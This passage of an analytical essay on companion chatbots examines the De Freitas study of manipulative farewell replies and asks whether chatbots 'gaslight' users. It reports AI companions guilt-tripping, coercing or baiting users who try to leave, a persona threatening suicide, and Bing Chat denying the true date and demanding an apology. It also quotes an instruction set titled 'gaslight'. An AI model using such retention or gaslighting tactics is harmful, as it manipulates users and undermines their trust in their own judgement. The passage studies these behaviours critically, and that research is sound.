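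Their evidence doesn't establish that. They interviewed users and read excerpts from chats, but they saw no system prompts or internal documents and spoke to no one who had built the products. The suicide threat, for example, came from a persona that another user had based on a possessive character with a mental illness, from a book Participant 8 didn't know. A model that plays such a character well will write possessive lines, whether or not anyone at Character.AI wants it to. The company can still be at fault for letting the threat through, and Participant 8 hoped that companies would filter what such characters can write.

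The six general assistants raise a similar difficulty. They also flirted, professed love and asked for reassurance, although their makers sell them mainly for other purposes. Participants had often shaped these companions themselves. Participant 11 would tell Grok that they were about to have an intimate conversation, and Participant 3 said that he had created his companion. Possessiveness can also be part of a persona's appeal. The customised Claude that Vera fell in love with introduced itself to Tait as "possessive, protective, devoted".

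Two terms from Oxford research on ordinary phone apps are useful here. For *Computers as Bad Social Actors*, Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek (2023) surveyed 80 smartphone users about automated messages they disliked and studied 11 of them more closely. They distinguished social dark patterns, which manipulate people by playing on guilt or other emotions, from social anti-patterns, which upset people because a designer failed to foresee how a message would come across. They deliberately left intent out of their definition of a dark pattern, because intentions are rarely clear-cut and even a well-meant reminder can shame someone.

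The suicide threat fits an anti-pattern better than a dark pattern, because it frightened a user away from AI relationships altogether, which hardly benefits Character.AI. The BIMOBIMO quarrels are a stronger candidate for a dark pattern, since the company earned money when they dragged on. But with a daily limit, any long conversation brings in more money, whether it is friendly or hostile. A deliberate scheme would be much more likely if quarrels broke out more often just before the limit, or more often among free users than subscribers, but one participant's account can't show whether they did.

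Some features, such as message limits and animated faces, are plainly the company's choice. So are notifications, because a model can't send them unless the app allows it. A company therefore decided that Participant 16's companion could contact her while she was away, even if nobody chose the jealous wording. Replika's company also wrote much of the material that encouraged users to believe the chatbot had feelings. The app-store description said that Replika "genuinely cares about you", and one advertisement showed a Replika texting a selfie and saying that it would dream about its user.

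Laestadius and colleagues called the company's ambiguity about whether Replika was sentient "seemingly intentional", which seems fair given that marketing. But that doesn't mean anyone planned for Replika to cry when a user mentioned deletion. At the time, the app combined scripted lines with text from a language model, and posts alone can't show which made it cry. Users often thought Replika mirrored what they told it, which might explain why some depressed users ended up with a companion that seemed depressed.

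If companies did set out to keep people talking, making users feel validated and understood probably worked better than the behaviour they hated most. The jealousy and sexual pressure annoyed people, and the threat drove one away. Participant 10 consulted her companion more often because it validated her, Participant 7 thought his money was well spent because he felt understood, and neither complained about this treatment.

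## Do companion apps try to stop users from leaving, and does it work?

Most of the popular companion apps sometimes answer a goodbye with a line that makes it harder to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found such lines in 37.4% of the farewell replies collected from five apps. In an experiment, similar lines kept people in the conversation an average of 26 to 82 seconds longer than an ordinary goodbye did.

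De Freitas studies marketing at Harvard Business School, and his earlier work found that companion chatbots can make people less lonely. He and his co-authors chose to study goodbyes because a user who types one has said they are leaving, and the app can respond before they go. He said in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that a company that earns money from engagement is "tempted to leverage" this moment.

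### How often people say goodbye

The researchers searched three sets of conversations for 60 common farewells, including "goodbye", "gtg" and "ttyl". Farewells appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot that has been online since 2008. The rate was about half that in the other two sets: 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellbeing app built on a large language model, and 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier loneliness experiment, in which people talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day.

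Most conversations therefore end without a goodbye. Longer conversations are more likely to include one, and more than half of the longest do. Part of that increase is probably because the researchers searched whole conversations, and a longer conversation has more places where "bye" could appear. People who talk for longer may also treat the chatbot more like a person. None of the three sets of conversations comes from Replika, Character.AI or the other large commercial apps, so the rate of goodbyes on those apps is unknown.

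### What the apps replied

For the audit, the researchers collected 200 farewell replies from each of six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. The language model GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with the companion. The researchers then sent a stock goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They used a new account or a fresh conversation each time so nothing carried over from earlier chats. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they chose characters at random from the popular ones on the screen.

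Two of the authors then read the replies, drew up six categories of manipulation and sorted the replies into them. The percentages in the last column are shares of the 1,000 replies from the five apps other than Flourish.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 12.8% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 7.9% |
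| Emotional pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 19.8% | 7.4% |
| Fear of missing out | "I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 15.5% | 5.8% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 13.4% | 5.0% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on as if the user had not said it | 3.2% | 1.2% |

Some replies fell into more than one category, so the columns add up to slightly more than the totals.

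PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies, at 59%, followed by Talkie at 57%, Replika at 31%, Character.AI at 26.5% and Chai at 13.5%. Flourish produced none in 200 replies, so its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which is far below Chai's. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose, and it sold no premium extras at the time. Its result shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, but Flourish differs from the other five apps in too many ways to tell why it does.

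The overall rate depends heavily on counting remarks like "You're leaving already?" as manipulation. Friends say this to each other, and many people would take it as a compliment. The remark was also unusually apt in the audit, because the user was leaving after only four messages. Without this category, called premature exit, the rate for the five apps would fall from 37.4% to about 25%.

The two coders agreed almost perfectly, which shows that the categories are easy to apply. But they had written the categories themselves, so their agreement can't show that other people would find the replies manipulative. The researchers also didn't compare the replies with how people respond to a goodbye, such as how often friends ask where someone is going.

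### Why reports give both 37% and 43%

Futurism's *Dark Pattern Trap* reported that 43% of replies were manipulative, while Harvard Gazette reported just over 37%. The working paper's abstract gives 43%, but its results list 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000, or 37.4%. Including Flourish's 200 replies would lower the figure to 31.2%.

De Freitas and colleagues don't explain the 43% figure. It matches the average for PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika and Character.AI (43.4%), so it may be left over from a draft that did not include Chai. They have since stopped using it. Summaries of two talks by De Freitas, Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026) and HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), both give "over one-third", and 37.4% is the better figure to use.

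### How many conversations this would affect

The 37.4% is a share of goodbyes, and most conversations don't include one. If an app's users say goodbye in 11.5% of conversations, as on Flourish, and the app answers 37.4% of those goodbyes with a manipulative line, such lines would appear in 4.3% of conversations. With Cleverbot's farewell rate of 23.2%, they would appear in 8.7%. A user who has one conversation a day would therefore see about one to three of these lines a month. With PolyBuzz's rate of manipulative replies, they would appear in 7% to 14% of conversations, and with Chai's, in 2% to 3%.

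This calculation assumes that the app's users say goodbye about as often as people in the three datasets, and no more than once per conversation. It also assumes that companions answer real users the way they answered GPT-4o, and that users stay long enough to read the reply. The estimate is probably too low for people who have long conversations, since they say goodbye more often.

### Whether the lines keep people talking

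De Freitas and colleagues built their own companion, Jessie, on OpenAI's GPT-4 to test whether these replies work. In May 2025, 1,161 US adults each chatted with it for 15 minutes. They then saw a notice that the required time was over, with instructions to choose one of three goodbyes to send.

Jessie answered with one of six lines, assigned at random. One was an ordinary farewell, and the other five came from the audit, one for each tactic except ignoring the goodbye. (Harvard Gazette reported that all six tactics worked, but the team tested only five.) The fear-of-missing-out line, "before you go, I want to say one more thing," was meant to make participants curious. Participants could then press a prominent button to end the chat or carry on for up to ten minutes. The researchers paid them for the extra time but didn't tell them beforehand, so no one could have stayed for the money.

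| Jessie's reply | Further messages | Further seconds | Further words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 9.9 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 10.5 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 13.8 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 16.1 |
| Curiosity hook | 3.60 | 98 | 17.4 |

All five lines beat the ordinary goodbye on all three measures, by margins too large to plausibly be due to chance. The paper's best-known claim, that manipulative farewells raise engagement "by up to 14×", comes from the messages column, which shows a rise from 0.23 to 3.60. That rise is a little over 14 times the starting figure, but the starting figure is close to zero. At least three-quarters of the people who got an ordinary goodbye sent nothing more. The hook gained three or four short messages and 82 seconds. Those 82 seconds are about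 1% of the two hours a day that Character.AI says its users spend on the service.

The experiment shows that the other five lines delay people more than an ordinary goodbye does, but not how much of the delay comes from emotional pressure and how much from leaving the conversation open. In the ordinary goodbye, Jessie wished the participant a calm and peaceful day, which closes a conversation, while the other five lines all invite an answer. A friendly question with no pressure, such as "What are you up to tonight?", might have kept people talking as well, but the researchers didn't test one.

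The effect on total use would be very small if real users behaved like these participants. Given the mix of tactics in the audit, the delays in the experiment average about 15 seconds per goodbye, or two to four seconds per conversation, since most conversations include no goodbye. A company would gain almost nothing from this unless the messages delay attached users much longer than they delayed strangers to the chatbot, or affect whether people come back the next day, neither of which the experiment measured.

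### Curiosity, anger and good manners

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and whether they had thought it would be enjoyable to continue. The researchers ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether a reply changed a feeling and whether people with more of that feeling went on to chat more.

Curiosity helped explain why the hook led people to send more messages, write more words and stay longer. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five lines, but not the extra time, which suggests annoyed people wrote a quick objection and left. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. The line about existing solely for the user seems, if anything, to have made people less curious about what Jessie would write next.

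Participants' replies fit this fairly well. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, 50 for each line. Everyone in the hook group showed curiosity, with replies such as "Sure what is it?" About a third of those whose arm Jessie had "grabbed" objected, and one asked, "Are you threatening me?" Another participant answered the plea not to leave with "you're going to stop existing lol".

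Across the 250 conversations, 43% of participants replied politely, 31% showed curiosity and 15% reacted negatively (a reply could count in more than one category). One participant in the arm-grabbing group offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST". Three-quarters of participants repeated that they were leaving, which means much of the engagement counted in the experiment came from people trying to leave politely. The mediation analysis could not test the role of politeness because the questionnaire did not measure it.

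The absence of guilt is only slightly reassuring, because these participants had known Jessie for just 15 minutes and the researchers had doubted beforehand that this was long enough to produce guilt. By contrast, Laestadius and colleagues analysed Reddit posts by Replika users, and those who wrote about guilt felt responsible for their companion.

### Whether a longer conversation makes the hook stronger

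In June 2025, the team ran a second experiment with 1,160 US adults from a nationally representative sample. Participants talked to the companion for either 5 or 15 minutes and then received either an ordinary goodbye or the curiosity hook. The hook worked again, and conversation length made no detectable difference to any of the three measures. De Freitas told Harvard Gazette that no one should feel "immune to this."

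The result shows that the tactic can work without a relationship. But an extra ten minutes is too short to test whether a relationship makes a difference, since many users spend months with a companion.

In the experiment, the hook raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale. Expected enjoyment was about 57 with or without it, so people who stayed evidently didn't expect to enjoy themselves more than people who left.

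However, curiosity may matter less than the researchers suggest. Their analysis of this experiment attributes only six or seven of the extra seconds, and about 0.3 of a message, to participants' curiosity ratings. The same hook added 82 seconds and more than three messages in the first experiment. If the gain was similar this time, the ratings account for less than a tenth of it. The true share could be larger, because ratings given afterwards are a crude measure of a passing feeling. Habit probably plays a part too, since people are used to asking what it is when someone says they have one more thing to say.

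### Which lines put people off an app

A tactic that keeps users for another minute could cost a company money if it drives them away later. To study this, the team showed 1,137 US adults a short exchange from an app run by an invented company, Companiona. The user said they were leaving, and the companion replied with one of the five manipulative lines or with "Okay. That's all for now." Participants rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, and how much the company deserved to be sued.

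| Companion's reply | Would stop using the app | Would criticise it to others | Company deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reply | 46 | 35 | 17 |
| Curiosity hook | 43 | 36 | 17 |
| Premature exit | 48 | 39 | 16 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 60 | 52 | 20 |
| Emotional neglect | 70 | 62 | 31 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 74 | 67 | 37 |

Participants reacted strongly to coercive and needy replies but barely reacted to the curiosity hook. The best predictor of their reaction was how manipulative they thought the reply was. For replies that involved arm-grabbing or pressure to respond, an unpleasant tone mattered about as much. The hook is polite and fairly cheerful, so it gives people little reason to take offence.

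Participants still rated all five lines, including the hook, as more manipulative than the neutral reply. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that people are "not very good at detecting" this kind of manipulation. The survey supports a slightly different conclusion, that people notice some manipulation in the hook but don't hold it against the company.

The answers about legal responsibility are hard to interpret. Even the neutral reply scored 58 out of 100 on a separate question about whether the company should be liable, so many participants may have been thinking about a company's general responsibility for its chatbot. Even the arm-grabbing reply scored below the midpoint on whether the company deserved to be sued.

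These were also reactions to a few lines of text from an app that nobody had used, and people who say they would leave an app often don't. Some less artificial evidence emerged by accident after the first experiment, when a participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's farewell on Reddit and others called theirs "clingy", "whiny" and "possessive". One compared it to a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide. The Character.AI persona also threatened suicide when Participant 8 tried to end their relationship.

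The hook looks like the best of the five lines for a company, because it kept people longest and didn't measurably harm their opinion of the app. De Freitas advised companies to reconsider these tactics, or at least to consider "maybe only using some of them rather than others". This is sensible business advice, but a company that followed the second part would keep the hook, the tactic users are least likely to resist. He seems aware of this problem, since he told Karpas that tactics people don't recognise as manipulative are "particularly pernicious" and suggested that regulators might want to define which ones are acceptable.

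Existing design advice could also easily miss the hook. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* reports that other researchers want companies to stop using simulated distress, implied neglect and guilt-inducing language as default responses. Those rules would cover "Please don't leave, I need you!" but not a hook like "one more thing".

### How far the findings apply to real users

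The audit tested real apps with an artificial user. GPT-4o wrote short, casual messages and usually asked follow-up questions, so its goodbye probably often interrupted a lively exchange. Real users have a shared history with their companion, and may have told it to be clingy or to leave them alone. Because of these differences, the true rate for real users could be higher or lower than the audit found. The results may also be out of date. The researchers had finished at least part of the audit by May 2025, when they used lines from it in their first experiment, and the apps can change their models at any time.

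The experiments used real users, but they said goodbye because a notice told them to and didn't necessarily have their own reason to leave, such as being tired or late for work. That may have made them easier to delay. However, they were paid participants who had just finished a task, so they may have been keener to leave than someone chatting for pleasure. The team has published its data and code, but ethics rules prevent it from sharing the transcripts, so outsiders can't check how Jessie followed up the promise of one more thing.

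The second experiment replicated the hook's effect with new participants, but the same team ran it. No independent group appears to have repeated the audit or the experiments. None of the five companies seems to have published a detailed response, although any of them could count from its own logs how often its characters plead with users who say goodbye.

Independent user reports and product tests are consistent with the audit's findings. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, users described companions that coaxed them into continuing. US PIRG, a consumer group, tested AI-powered toys in 2025 and found that two of them at times discouraged testers from leaving, according to FlowingData (2025). This evidence makes it less likely that the audit's method produced its findings, but it can't confirm the audit's percentages.

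Real chat logs also suggest that conversations with emotional content tend to be longer. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, conversations continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, they continued more than 50% longer. This is a correlation, and people already absorbed in a conversation are probably more likely both to flirt and to stay.

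### Is a curiosity hook manipulation?

De Freitas and colleagues argue that the hook is manipulative partly because it keeps people talking without making the conversation more enjoyable. This isn't convincing on its own, because people also read bad news and finish disappointing novels to find out what happens, without necessarily being manipulated. Participants in the experiments could also see an exit button, and the delay lasted less than a minute and a half.

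Some users don't mind a chatbot's manipulation even when they recognise it. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) examines how people respond to dark patterns in language models. Most reactions it describes are hostile or resigned, but a smaller group accepted the behaviour because they liked the comfort, validation or convenience that came with it. Someone who enjoys a companion with secrets to share may likewise enjoy being tempted to stay.

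The hook comes just after the user has said they are leaving. The companion could tell the user what it has to say right away, and holding it back has no obvious purpose except to make the user ask.

A chatbot that says "I want to say one more thing" usually has nothing to hold back, whereas a friend who says it generally does. A language model writes its reply a fragment at a time, so it normally hasn't composed the "one more thing" when it produces those words, and it will make something up if the user asks. The selfie in the audit's example is a clearer case, since a chatbot can't have taken one that day.

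According to summaries of De Freitas's 2026 talks, curiosity does less to keep people in a conversation when they perceive manipulative intent. The summaries give no figures, but if the result is sound, curiosity hooks work partly because users take them at face value, which means they bypass users' judgement, as emotional manipulation does.

On balance, the hook seems to be manipulation, though a single "one more thing" is a very mild case. It becomes serious when the user loses more than a minute to it, as with the requests for payment that followed some Replika companions' advances.

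## Why do users say a chatbot is gaslighting them, and is that the right word?

Users who say that a chatbot is gaslighting them are usually complaining that it has wrongly told them they misremember, misunderstand or overreact. Most such replies have ordinary technical causes, and most don't meet the definitions of gaslighting used by philosophers and sociologists. A few come close, and whether they count depends largely on whether gaslighting requires someone who intends it.

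### Four complaints with one name

Sometimes users mean only that the chatbot contradicts itself. In *5.2 regressed behavior, bad memory, hallucinates*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person wrote that ChatGPT explained a method as applying X to Y, but applied Z to Y when asked for the solution. Someone complained later in the thread that ChatGPT was "always gaslighting me, talking down to me". A Character.AI user told 404 Media that her characters had begun to get stuck in loops, saying they would do something and never doing it.

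A chatbot can also deny its own earlier words. The best-known case dates from February 2023, when Microsoft had just opened its search assistant, Bing Chat, to its first testers. A user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing Chat correctly gave the date as 12 February 2023 but said the film, released in December 2022, wasn't out yet. When the user pointed out the contradiction, it retracted the date and insisted that the year was 2022. It suggested that the user's phone was faulty, wrote "You have not been a good user" and asked for an apology. People who shared the screenshots called this gaslighting, and users still apply the word to chatbots.

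In an early case, the same product denied a true claim about itself. That month, Ars Technica reported that a student had tricked Bing Chat into revealing its hidden instructions. Microsoft confirmed the instructions were genuine. When users showed Bing Chat the article, it called the story a hoax and attacked the source.

More recent complaints are often about being treated as unreasonable. The forum user who felt talked down to had told ChatGPT they were frustrated and needed to cook, and it responded as though talking them "off a ledge". Reddit users said they felt "infantilized" by replies that assumed they were panicking when they only wanted information, according to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*. A user in another forum thread, *Overcorrection in v5.2 is abusive*, objected that ChatGPT had started saying "you're not crazy" a lot, which can unsettle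 someone who hadn't raised the question. A third thread, *Please don’t retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, describes a model that "corrects" points the user never made.

OpenAI largely conceded the complaint about tone when it released a replacement model in March 2026. *GPT-5.3 Instant* acknowledged feedback that the previous model could seem "overly cautious or preachy" and promised fewer moralizing preambles.

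These reports come mostly from users of general assistants, but companion apps run on the same kind of model. Such failures probably hurt companion users more, because the chatbot may forget or deny something personal, such as a wedding date, rather than a step in a calculation.

### How a model produces these replies without a plan

Missing text is probably the most common cause of false denials in long relationships. The software may cut old messages from the context window without marking the gap, in which case the model can't distinguish a removed conversation from one that never happened. The user may still be able to read the whole conversation on their phone.

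Stored memory only partly fills the gap, because the software, often with the help of a second model, has to predict which details are worth saving. It can leave out the one thing the user cared about. It can also save "Ruth might move to Lisbon" as "Ruth lives in Lisbon", and the companion then repeats the mistake in the same confident tone as accurate details.

A chatbot can contradict itself without any memory failure because chance affects every reply. Many users have seen this when they asked an app to regenerate a reply and got a different one. A person who gave opposite answers on two occasions would have changed their mind or been lying, but a chatbot that does so by chance has done neither.

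Persona instructions can turn a memory lapse into an argument. The honest explanation for a forgotten conversation is that the text is no longer available to the model. A character who is supposed to be a marine biologist with a flat and a job can't give that explanation without admitting to being software, which many system prompts forbid. The model has to generate a reason that fits the character, such as that the conversation never took place. If the character is proud or jealous, a denial will often be the more convincing reply.

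Filters cause a different kind of inconsistency, because two systems produce the replies but the user sees them as coming from one companion. In early 2023, Replika companions began to answer sexual messages with "Let's do something we're both comfortable with", according to Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023). A Vice report from the same period, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes companions that bluntly changed the subject and some that seemed not to remember who their users were. To the user, an affectionate partner had suddenly turned cold without explaining why. Chen and Hiniker cite earlier research that found this sort of uncertainty among people in AI relationships and traced it to technical failures and content moderation.

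Asking the chatbot why it said something rarely helps. A model has little or no access to the process that produced an earlier reply, so it generates a plausible explanation instead. It may also have little information about the product it is part of, especially about events after its training. Bing Chat couldn't check its own history against the Ars Technica story, and it may have called the story a hoax because that word is common in arguments about embarrassing news. Chatbots also wrongly claim human traits. Zhang and colleagues quote a Replika that claimed "I don't feel like an AI anymore", and others claimed to be pregnant.

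Apologies are misleading in a similar way. After a complaint, a chatbot is likely to write "I'm sorry, it won't happen again", but writing it doesn't change the model. Nothing carries over to the next conversation unless the software saves a note or the apology is still in the context window. Users then see a partner who apologises and does the same thing a week later, a pattern many people associate with emotional abuse.

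Bing Chat probably gave the year as 2022 because most of its training text came from 2022 or earlier. The argument probably went on because each reply became part of the text that the model had to continue, and text containing a quarrel is likely to continue with more quarrelling. Microsoft said that very long chats could confuse the model, and within a week it limited chats to five exchanges.

Newer tests support the idea that longer conversations carry more risk. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used an AI-simulated user to push ten models towards 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, including manipulation. The models misbehaved in 9.8% of dialogues with one exchange and 28.1% of those with seven. Seven exchanges fit easily into any modern context window, so text dropping out of it can't explain the rise. In the seven-exchange dialogues, roughly 4.6% went wrong at the first reply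 and about 4% more at each later one. The models therefore didn't clearly get worse as they went along, and most of the increase seems to come from having more chances to fail.

### A promise made on Monday and denied on Thursday

Several of these causes can combine, as in this example with Sam and his companion Iris, the invented pair from the account of how the software works. On Monday evening, Sam asks Iris to stop bringing up Dana, his former girlfriend, and Iris promises to stop. On Thursday she mentions Dana anyway, and when Sam objects, she says she never promised anything.

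| What the model could see | Monday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Iris is Sam's dry-witted girlfriend and never steps out of the role | The same |
| Stored notes | Sam has a sister, Ruth, and had a job interview | The same, plus "Sam is upset about his ex, Dana" |
| Recent conversation | Monday's chat, including what Sam said about Dana | Wednesday's and Thursday's chats only |
| Sam's latest message | A request not to mention Dana again | A complaint that Iris has broken Monday's promise |

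On Monday, the request is in the model's context window, and a promise is the obvious reply. Later that night, the software summarizes the chat in a note that correctly records that Dana upsets Sam but leaves out the promise. Sam and Iris talk for hours over the next two days, and Monday's text drops out of the context window.

On Thursday, Sam says he slept badly. Because the model has a note about something that upsets him, it has Iris ask whether he was thinking about Dana, a breach that a better note would have prevented.

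Sam replies that she promised. Two continuations now fit the text reasonably well. Iris could apologise, which most current models favour because they tend to agree with the user, or she could say that she never promised that and perhaps he dreamt it, since he has hardly slept. If the model generates the denial, the remark about sleep will sound to Sam like a calculated attack on his memory. The model generated it because Sam had mentioned his bad night a few lines earlier, and lack of sleep is a good explanation for a false memory.

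Like the other reply, the apology would have been a guess about what Iris would say. The model still had no access to Monday's promise, and it would have been just as likely to apologise if Sam had made the promise up. But Sam would have experienced the apology as kindness and the other reply as gaslighting.

If Sam then asks why she denied it, Iris may say she was embarrassed, or jealous of Dana. She may promise to do better, but unless the software saves that promise, she could break it the following week.

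Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that statements and promises always create commitments, but that when a chatbot produces the words, no one can properly be held to them. Iris's promise to Sam had this problem from the start. Sam feels entitled to have the promise kept, but Iris can't take on an obligation, and nobody at the company knows that the promise exists.

If the app keeps his chat history, Sam can scroll up and find Monday's promise in writing, which victims of gaslighting often can't do. After a voice call with no transcript, he would have only his memory to rely on.

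### What the word means to people who study it

The term comes from Patrick Hamilton's 1938 play *Gas Light* and the 1944 film version. In the film, Gregory marries Paula to get at jewels hidden in her house. He searches the attic at night, which makes the gaslights dim downstairs, and when Paula notices, he tells her she is imagining things. He also hides objects so that she appears to have moved them and forgotten. She gradually stops trusting her own mind.

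Much of the philosophical debate starts from a 2014 essay by Kate Abramson (its opening appears in a reading list reposted by Philosophy News, 2022). In *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting*, Spear (2019) accepts much of her account but gives more weight to the victim's reasoning. Sweet (2019), in *The Sociology of Gaslighting*, draws on life-story interviews with women in domestic violence support groups. Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence*, defends the least demanding of the four accounts. All four accounts concern what people do to each other, so applying them to chatbots requires some extrapolation.

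| Account | Does it need intent? | Does it need a motive? | Does it need unequal power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abramson | An aim, which can be unconscious | Yes, an inability to tolerate disagreement | No, but the gaslighter needs some hold over the target |
| Sweet | Apparently, since she defines it as "a set of attempts" | No particular one, though her cases involve control | Yes, for it to do serious damage |
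| Spear | Yes, the goal of destroying the target's trust in herself | Usually control | No, but the target must trust the gaslighter |
| Kirk-Giannini | Only the intention to communicate the claim | No | No, but the target must take the claim seriously |

According to Abramson, a gaslighter tries, "consciously or not", to make someone feel that her reactions, perceptions, memories or beliefs are "utterly without grounds". She distinguishes this from dismissing someone, or not taking them seriously, because a gaslighter wants the target to stop taking herself seriously. Gaslighting almost always involves many incidents over a long time. In *Gaslighting*, the Turkish edition of her book, Abramson (2024) calls Gregory, the husband in the film *Gaslight*, a caricature. Real gaslighters often have no conscious wish to drive anyone mad.

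In Abramson's view, the gaslighter demands that the target see things his way and backs this up with a threat, often unspoken, such as the loss of his affection. Spear thinks this overlooks the importance of the victim's trust in the gaslighter. Threats alone might make her do as she was told, but they would give her no reason to change her opinion of herself. She changes it because she trusts him. She also trusts her own judgement, but he has made that judgement the subject of their disagreement, so she has to give up some of her trust in either him or herself.

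It can be reasonable to face that choice. In Spear's example, a close friend says that you have been misremembering things lately and that it might be an early sign of Alzheimer's disease, and you ought to listen. Gaslighting imitates that situation. Spear advises giving up trust in your own mind only because of evidence, never to avoid conflict. Sam can find the evidence by scrolling up to the messages from a few days earlier.

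Users generally know that a chatbot isn't a person, but they may still trust it enough to doubt themselves. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, cites an experiment with general-knowledge questions in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes of belief better than seeing it as conscious did. So a user could think of Iris as a program and still take her word over their own. Magnus (2025), in *On Trusting Chatbots*, adds that the methods people use to judge more familiar sources don't settle when to believe a chatbot.

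Sweet asks why gaslighting ruins some people's lives and not others'. She argues that anyone can try to make a partner feel crazy, but the attempt does real damage when the abuser can exploit inequalities of gender, race, immigration status or money. She cites a survey of 2,500 women who had called a US domestic violence hotline. Nearly three-quarters said a partner had deliberately done things to make them feel they were losing their mind. About half said a partner had threatened to report them to the authorities as "crazy" to keep them from getting something they wanted or needed.

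Sweet interviewed women whose abusers could turn courts, police and employers against them. A companion chatbot has no comparable power over its user. It can't call the police, and *Technological folie à deux* points out that a dissatisfied user can give it new instructions or start a fresh conversation. Starting again is harder for someone who would lose a year of shared history, but even that user is in a much less vulnerable position than the women Sweet interviewed.

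Kirk-Giannini looks at the choice the victim faces rather than the gaslighter's purposes. She must either believe what she hears and conclude that something is wrong with her own competence, or reject it and conclude that someone she relies on is unreliable or worse. In his standard case, a graduate student tells fellow students that she is being sidelined because she is a woman, and they explain away every example. He thinks they gaslight her even if they are just being contrary.

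The account needs a limit, or every disagreement would count. Kirk-Giannini used to say that gaslighting must challenge a basic ability, such as sight or memory. Scott Hill, another philosopher, objected with a version of the example in which the student's peers tell her that women are incapable of advanced statistics. That is surely gaslighting, but advanced statistics is not a basic ability. In a 2025 paper, Kirk-Giannini therefore drops "basic" and asks how strongly the claim, if true, would show that the hearer is incompetent. If someone tells you that a vase right in front of you is blue when you see yellow, and they are right, your mistake would suggest that your eyesight had failed. A slip somewhere in a hard calculation would suggest very little about your competence. He says that peers who assert such a slip without explanation seem closer to "bullshitting", in Harry Frankfurt's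 sense of talking without caring what is true.

This test separates the chatbot cases fairly well. Bing Chat's insistence about the year resembles the vase case, because a person who got the year wrong while holding a working phone would have good reason to worry about themselves. A contradiction about X, Y and Z doesn't challenge anyone's competence. Iris's denial falls in between. People do misremember promises, so "I never said that" is a weak challenge, but "you must have dreamt it" is a stronger one, and months of such replies would be stronger still.

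Complaints about tone fit the idea of moral gaslighting better. In *Moral Gaslighting*, Manne describes people who are made to feel morally defective, for instance overly suspicious or unforgiving, for a state of mind they are entitled to. A companion that calls a user cruel for being angry about a broken promise would be a good example. ChatGPT's "take a breath" is a poorer one, because it treats the user as fragile rather than bad.

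### Can a chatbot gaslight if it intends nothing?

The simplest answer is that "gaslighting" is the wrong word. Abramson and Spear both require the gaslighter to aim at the victim's trust in herself, and Bagnoli (2023), in *Normative Isolation*, calls domination the "constitutive aim" of gaslighting. When Iris denied her promise, the model was continuing a text. Manoli and colleagues report that one of three Replika users who had particularly disturbing experiences in role-play believed the chatbot hadn't directly intended the harm.

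The graduate student's case is the best objection to requiring a manipulative purpose. Her peers may have had no wish to undermine her, and most people would still say that they gaslit her. In *Dilemmatic Gaslighting*, Kirk-Giannini also argues that if gaslighting required such a purpose, nobody could be confident of identifying it without knowing what someone else was thinking. Abramson already concedes part of this point by writing "consciously or not", since an aim someone doesn't know they have can be hard to tell from no aim at all.

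But the peers meant what they said. They understood that they were contradicting someone about her own life, and they could have asked themselves whether they knew better. Even Kirk-Giannini's account requires that the speaker intentionally communicate the claim. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can do that, though it is more plausible that a model has intentions when it carries out long tasks as an agent than when it fills in the next line of a romance. For ordinary lapses like Iris's, the simple answer that nobody was trying to do anything to Sam seems right, both by common sense and by most of the theories.

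A person can supply the intent behind some chatbots' gaslighting. *Botender* (2025), a paper on a tool that lets online communities design a shared chatbot, reproduces a set of instructions titled "gaslight". The bot was to deny clear facts, give contradictory answers about past conversations, and tell emotional users "You're being unreasonable". Whoever wrote this may have been joking, but they planned the effect in some detail. *Can a Large Language Model Be a Gaslighter?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a subtler example. A chatbot running on Meta's Llama 2 suggests to a woman named Lucy that she has "unconscious motivations", and she starts to wonder whether she really played the flute for love of music.

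In cases like the "gaslight" instructions, the person who wrote them is using the chatbot to gaslight the user. A user who saw only the chatbot's replies could not tell them apart from Iris's accidental denial.

### Is the effect on self-trust enough?

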